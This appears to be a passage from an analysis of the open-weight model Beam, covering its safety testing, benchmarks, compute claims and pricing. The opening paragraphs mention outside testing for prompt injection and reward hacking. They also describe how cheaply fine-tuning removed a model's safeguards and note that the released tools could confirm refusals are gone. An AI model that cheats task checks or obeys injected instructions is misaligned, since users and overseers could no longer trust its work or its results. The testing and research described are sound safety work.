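Outside firms also tested Beam before release. Gray Swan tested its resistance to adversarial prompts and to prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent reading it. It also tested for reward hacking, meaning cheating to pass a task's checks. Irregular tested Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These outside tests deserve extra weight because Reflection wrote the Iris suite and trained the model being tested.

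These results describe Beam as released, but anyone with the weights can change it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

The tools released with the weights measure how customisation changes Beam's capabilities and safety guardrails, which can help developers catch accidental damage. They probably draw on the Iris tests, since Reflection had promised to open-source the safety tests it built. A company that fine-tunes Beam on its customer-support records could run the tests before and after. If the refusal rate fell from 89% to 70%, it could add safety examples to the training data and try again. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can use the same tools to check that they are gone, and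 the licence doesn't forbid this.

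## Test results and the claim of lower computing cost

On the coding tests that Reflection published with the preview, Beam roughly matched GLM-5.2 and finished well behind the best Chinese open-weight models. Reflection's main selling point was that Beam gets its results with much less computation. Independent measurements since the release support a good part of that claim but also show a wide gap between Beam and the leading open-weight models.

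### Coding and agent tests

In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model uses a command line to do tasks such as building a program or repairing a server, and automatic checks test whether it succeeded. Pogorelec reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6%, Kimi K3 88.3%, GLM-5.2 81.0% and Beam 80.1%.

The 0.9-point difference between Beam and GLM-5.2 is too small to matter. Version 2.0 of the test had 89 tasks, and if version 2.1 has the same number, the difference is less than one task. In that case, Reflection must have averaged several attempts, because with one attempt per task, 71 successes would give 79.8% and 72 would give 80.9%, with no score in between.

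DeepSWE v1.1 is a harder test of software engineering. Beam scored 44.4%, just above GLM-5.2's 44.0%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.2%. Beam trails DeepSeek by 29.8 points on DeepSWE but only 10.5 on Terminal-Bench, probably because the strongest models have little room left to improve on Terminal-Bench. DeepSWE is likely to be the better guide to how well a model handles difficult repairs in a large code base.

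Reflection ran Beam itself but took the rival models' scores from Artificial Analysis and DataCurve, so the models may not all have been tested with the same harness. A table on CodeKK from the developer of Ornith, a family of open coding models, shows how much the harness can affect scores. It lists the same Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores that Reflection used for GLM-5.2 (81) and Kimi K3 (88.3), with Terminus-2, a simple harness from the test's developers, as the harness. With Anthropic's Claude Code instead, GLM-5.2 rises to 82.7, while Claude Opus 4.8 drops from 85 to 78.9.

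Pogorelec doesn't give the harness used for Beam's scores or the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. If Reflection used Mirror CLI, the harness Beam trained in, developers who run Beam in another tool will probably get somewhat lower results. The Ornith table also lists GLM-5.2 at 46.2 on DeepSWE, without naming the version. That is 2.2 points above the figure Reflection used, so Beam's 0.4-point lead over GLM-5.2 means very little. Kimi K3 scores 67.5 on DeepSWE, far ahead of both.

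### How Reflection calculated the saving

Reflection says that Beam does about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less inference compute, meaning the computation needed to run a finished model. According to Pogorelec, the company estimated this as

compute = 2 × active parameters × average number of tokens generated.

The compute figure is the number of FLOPs per token, estimated with the 2-FLOP rule, multiplied by the length of the answer. Reflection calls the figure approximate and says that it doesn't measure the cost of inference.

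GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters out of 753 billion, according to Willison (2026). Each of its tokens therefore takes 1.7 times as much compute as one of Beam's (40/23.4). For Beam's total compute to be three to four times lower, as claimed, its answers must also be shorter, with GLM-5.2 writing between 1.8 and 2.3 times as many tokens.

Suppose that Beam solves a problem in 10,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 needs 20,000. The formula gives

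Beam: 2 × 23.4 billion × 10,000 = 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP
GLM-5.2: 2 × 40 billion × 20,000 = 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP,

a ratio of 3.4.

Anyone can calculate the factor of 1.7 from the two architectures. The difference in answer length is less stable because it depends on the problems and the effort setting. At a lower effort setting, GLM-5.2 will give shorter and perhaps slightly worse answers. If its answers became as short as Beam's, Beam's compute saving would fall to a factor of 1.7. A fair test would run both models at several effort settings and compare the compute each needs to reach the same score.

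### What the formula leaves out

Pogorelec lists three omissions: processing the prompt, attention and serving overhead.

A model also runs every token of the prompt through its active parameters, at about the same 2 FLOP per parameter. This adds little computation for a mathematics problem with a 200-token prompt and 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Reflection's claim is about reasoning tests, and the formula is a reasonable approximation for most of them.

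It is much less suitable for agents, which read a lot. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) uses a representative agentic task with 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. If Beam performed that task, the formula would count only a sixth of the tokens that pass through its parameters. Suppose that GLM-5.2 reads the same 60,000 tokens and writes 24,000. By Reflection's formula it uses 3.4 times as much compute as Beam. With reading included, the ratio is

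(40 × 84,000) / (23.4 × 72,000) = 2.0.

The more prompt tokens the two models process, the closer the ratio gets to 1.7, because shorter outputs don't shorten the prompt. But processing a prompt token costs less than generating an output token, because a GPU can process many prompt tokens together and so uses its arithmetic units better. Additional prompt tokens therefore affect cost less than they affect FLOP.

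Beam's computing advantage over GLM-5.2 shrinks in long contexts because of attention. At about 150,000 tokens, the comparisons in Beam's nine global layers raise the work per new token from 47 billion FLOP to 80 billion, which is what GLM-5.2 needs for its active parameters alone. GLM-5.2 also needs computation for attention, so the two models require equal work only at a longer context, but its sparse attention makes that computation grow more slowly than Beam's. A team that keeps an entire code base in context is unlikely to get the saving that Reflection measured on short problems.

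Serving overhead includes the time GPUs spend waiting for data or work. It matters most to a company that runs Beam for a small number of users. Together AI's *Pricing* lists dedicated H100 GPUs at $5.49 an hour, and the FP8 version of Beam needs eight of them, or about $44 an hour. Together AI also sells Beam's output at $1.20 per million tokens. Ignoring input tokens, a private server would have to generate about 37 million tokens an hour, or 10,000 a second, before it became cheaper than buying the output. If the server is idle most of the day, the number of FLOP per answer has almost no effect on its cost.

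### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis had access to Beam before its release. In a post of 5 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026), the firm wrote that Beam would probably rank among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence". This phrase limits the comparison to models of similar ability.

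Artificial Analysis's main measure is its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on several tests. Beam scored 30 at release, which put it tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. On 27 October the firm replaced the index with a harder version, and Beam's score fell to about 17.7, although the model hadn't changed. Because the two scores come from different versions of the index, they can't be compared directly.

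Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a quarter of the new index to each of four areas:

| Area | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, office tasks for agents (15%); AutomationBench-AA, work in business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real repositories (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work (10%) |
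| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 70 research tasks in a terminal (15%); CritPt v2, 40 hard physics questions (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge and avoiding invented answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, 1,000 difficult questions from many fields (10%) |

FrontierCode grades a change by whether the repository's maintainer would accept it, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. A maintainer could reject a change that passes every test if it duplicates existing code or breaks the project's conventions.

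Beam was built for agentic work, and agentic tests make up 60% of this index, so too little weight on that work can't explain a low score. Tests with private question sets or held-out answers also make up 60%, which makes it harder for a model to score well by having trained on the questions. Outsiders can't rule that out for Beam on public tests. Beam may lose a little because it can't read images. Artificial Analysis gives models that accept images the pictures for some HLE-Diamond questions and the page images for GDP.pdf, but those two tests together make up only 15% of the index.

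### How many tokens Beam uses

The independent figures on output length are very good for Beam. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, listed Beam at 1.9 minutes per index task and 295 tokens per second. The firm calculates the time by dividing output tokens by speed, so these figures imply about 34,000 output tokens per task.

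The same calculation works for the other models, and its result doesn't depend on the hosts' speed. One copy of the table lists GLM-5.3 at 30.1 minutes and 66 tokens per second, and another lists it at 22.2 minutes and 89 tokens per second. Both give about 119,000 tokens. The last column below applies Reflection's formula to these token counts.

| Model | Index score | Active parameters | Output tokens per task | Compute relative to Beam |
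|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 104 billion | 71,000 | 9.4 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 35 | 50 billion | 78,000 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, maximum effort | 33 | 16 billion | 139,000 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum effort | 32 | 40 billion | 119,000 | 6.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 17 billion | 150,000 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, very high effort | 20 | 27 billion | 111,000 | 3.8 |
| K2 Horizon | 18 | 23 billion | 63,000 | 1.9 |
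| Beam 1.0 | 18 | 23 billion | 34,000 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 12 billion | 82,000 | 1.2 |

Beam generates the fewest tokens of any model in the table, by a wide margin. The most useful comparison is with K2 Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from the Institute of Foundation Models, which has the same score and number of active parameters but generates about twice as many tokens. Qwen3.8 27B scores slightly higher than Beam but generates more than three times as many tokens. Both comparisons use tests that Reflection didn't choose, and both support its general claim about efficiency.

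The results in the table don't confirm Reflection's specific claim about GLM-5.2, because the table doesn't include that model. Its successor, GLM-5.3, uses about six times Beam's compute, well above the three to four times that Reflection claimed for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.3 at maximum effort also scores 14 points more than Beam, so the extra tokens presumably improve its score.

A low token count could also come from giving up early on hard tasks, because the average includes failed tasks. Antonoglou described this failure as the danger of a careless length penalty. Giving up can't explain the whole difference, since Beam solves enough tasks to equal K2 Horizon. Counting tokens only on tasks that both models solved would show how much of the difference comes from efficient work.

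Kimi K3.1 Pro generates about twice as many tokens as Beam and scores 2.6 times as high, which shows that a high score doesn't require very long answers. But it has more than four times as many active parameters, so each token takes far more computation.

Short answers and fast hosts also make Beam quick. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* gave it the third-lowest time per task of all models measured, open or closed, behind GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, both at low effort. The measure leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for commands and tests to run, so a real coding job would speed up by less.

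### The comparison with DeepSeek

Reflection's chart of scores against tokens generated leaves out DeepSeek. Marshall reports that the chart covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from Meta. The omission is notable because DeepSeek has a strong reputation for efficiency and its V4.1 Flash clearly beat Beam on both coding tests.

Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and cited the early comment from Artificial Analysis. That comment doesn't mention DeepSeek, but later measurements support him on output length. The October update of V4.1 Flash writes about four times as many tokens per task as Beam. It has fewer active parameters, which offsets part of the difference, but it still uses 2.8 times as much compute per task.

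With that compute, V4.1 Flash scores 33 on the index, compared with Beam's 18. DeepSeek's figures come from its maximum effort setting. At a lower setting, it might match Beam's score with far fewer tokens, which could eliminate Beam's advantage. Antonoglou's statement is well supported for tokens per task, but it remains unproven for tokens at equal ability until someone measures V4.1 Flash at several settings beside Beam.

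### Price per token and cost per task

Customers pay by the token, so a model that uses fewer tokens can cost less overall even if its price per token is higher. Marshall illustrates this with two hypothetical models. The first costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. The second costs $2 per million but fixes the same bug with 10,000, for a total of 2 cents.

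Beam had no price on release day. By late November five providers offered it, including Baseten, Together AI and CoreWeave. Together AI charges the following prices per million tokens. Cached input is text that the host processed in an earlier request. The last column is the output price multiplied by the token counts above.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Output cost per index task |
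|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | $0.40 | $0.04 | $1.20 | 4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 17 cents |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 | 15 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | 52 cents |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 71 cents |

GLM-5.2 costs the same as GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open costs $1.25 for new input and $4.25 for output, more than three times Beam's price for each.

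These prices don't follow Reflection's compute formula closely. A token from GLM-5.2 takes 1.7 times as much compute as one from Beam but costs 3.7 times as much. DeepSeek's output costs the same as Beam's, although DeepSeek has a third fewer active parameters. Memory, demand and competition between hosts all affect the price, so compute ratios are a poor guide to what users pay.

Beam is cheaper than GLM-5.2 for every kind of token and probably writes fewer of them, so it should cost less for almost any task that both can do. The comparison with DeepSeek is closer and depends on how much the task involves reading. If Beam writes 12,000 tokens on PitchBook's task and DeepSeek writes four times as many, Beam costs 3.8 cents, with 2.4 cents for its 60,000 tokens of input and 1.4 cents for its output. DeepSeek costs 7.6 cents, about three quarters of it for output.

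However, an agent usually resends its earlier context with every request. If it makes 50 requests with an average of 40,000 tokens of earlier context, that adds two million cached tokens. These cost 8 cents with Beam and 1.2 cents with DeepSeek, raising Beam's total to 11.8 cents and DeepSeek's to 8.8 cents. With these assumptions, the two models cost the same at about 1.1 million cached tokens. At two million, DeepSeek would still be cheaper even if its longer answers doubled the context the agent had to resend.

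Coding agents often pass that point in a long session. Beam's low output therefore saves the most money on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but few steps, and less on the long agentic jobs Reflection intended it for. A host could change this by lowering its price for cached input.

Failed attempts also cost money. PitchBook defines the cost of a completed task as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. If the DeepSWE scores are used as success rates, Beam would need 2.3 attempts on average and DeepSeek 1.3. The short version of the task, without the cached tokens, would then cost 8.6 cents to complete with Beam and 10.2 cents with DeepSeek. Beam would still be 15% cheaper per completed task, compared with about 50% per attempt.

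This calculation favors the weaker model because it treats each attempt as independent and leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt failed. PitchBook points out that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. Even five minutes of a developer's time spent reviewing a bad change costs far more than all the tokens in the example.

### Where Beam stands in December 2026

Beam tied with K2 Horizon in the late-November comparison of 12 models, and only Nemotron 3.5 Super VL ranked below them. The comparison leaves out other models, including Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, and adding them could lower Beam's rank but not raise it.

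The most awkward comparison for Reflection is with Qwen3.8 27B, which scores 20 with 27 billion total parameters, about a nineteenth of Beam's number. In four-bit form, it would fit on a good home graphics card. However, it needs its very high effort setting to reach that score, and it generates so many tokens that it is slow. A company that already has the hardware for Beam might reasonably prefer Beam for its speed, but a developer with a single GPU has no reason to.

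Reflection said in October that Beam advanced the Western frontier of open models in coding and agentic work. Models from other Western developers now score higher on the index. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scores 31 with fewer active parameters than Beam, and Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26. Beam is still much faster and more concise than either.

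Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights after Artificial Analysis introduced the new index. Reflection would need to multiply its score by about 2.6 to catch up. FutureSearch gives the company an 8% chance of leading the open-weight ranking at any point before 2028, even though Reflection has reserved far more computing power for its next models.
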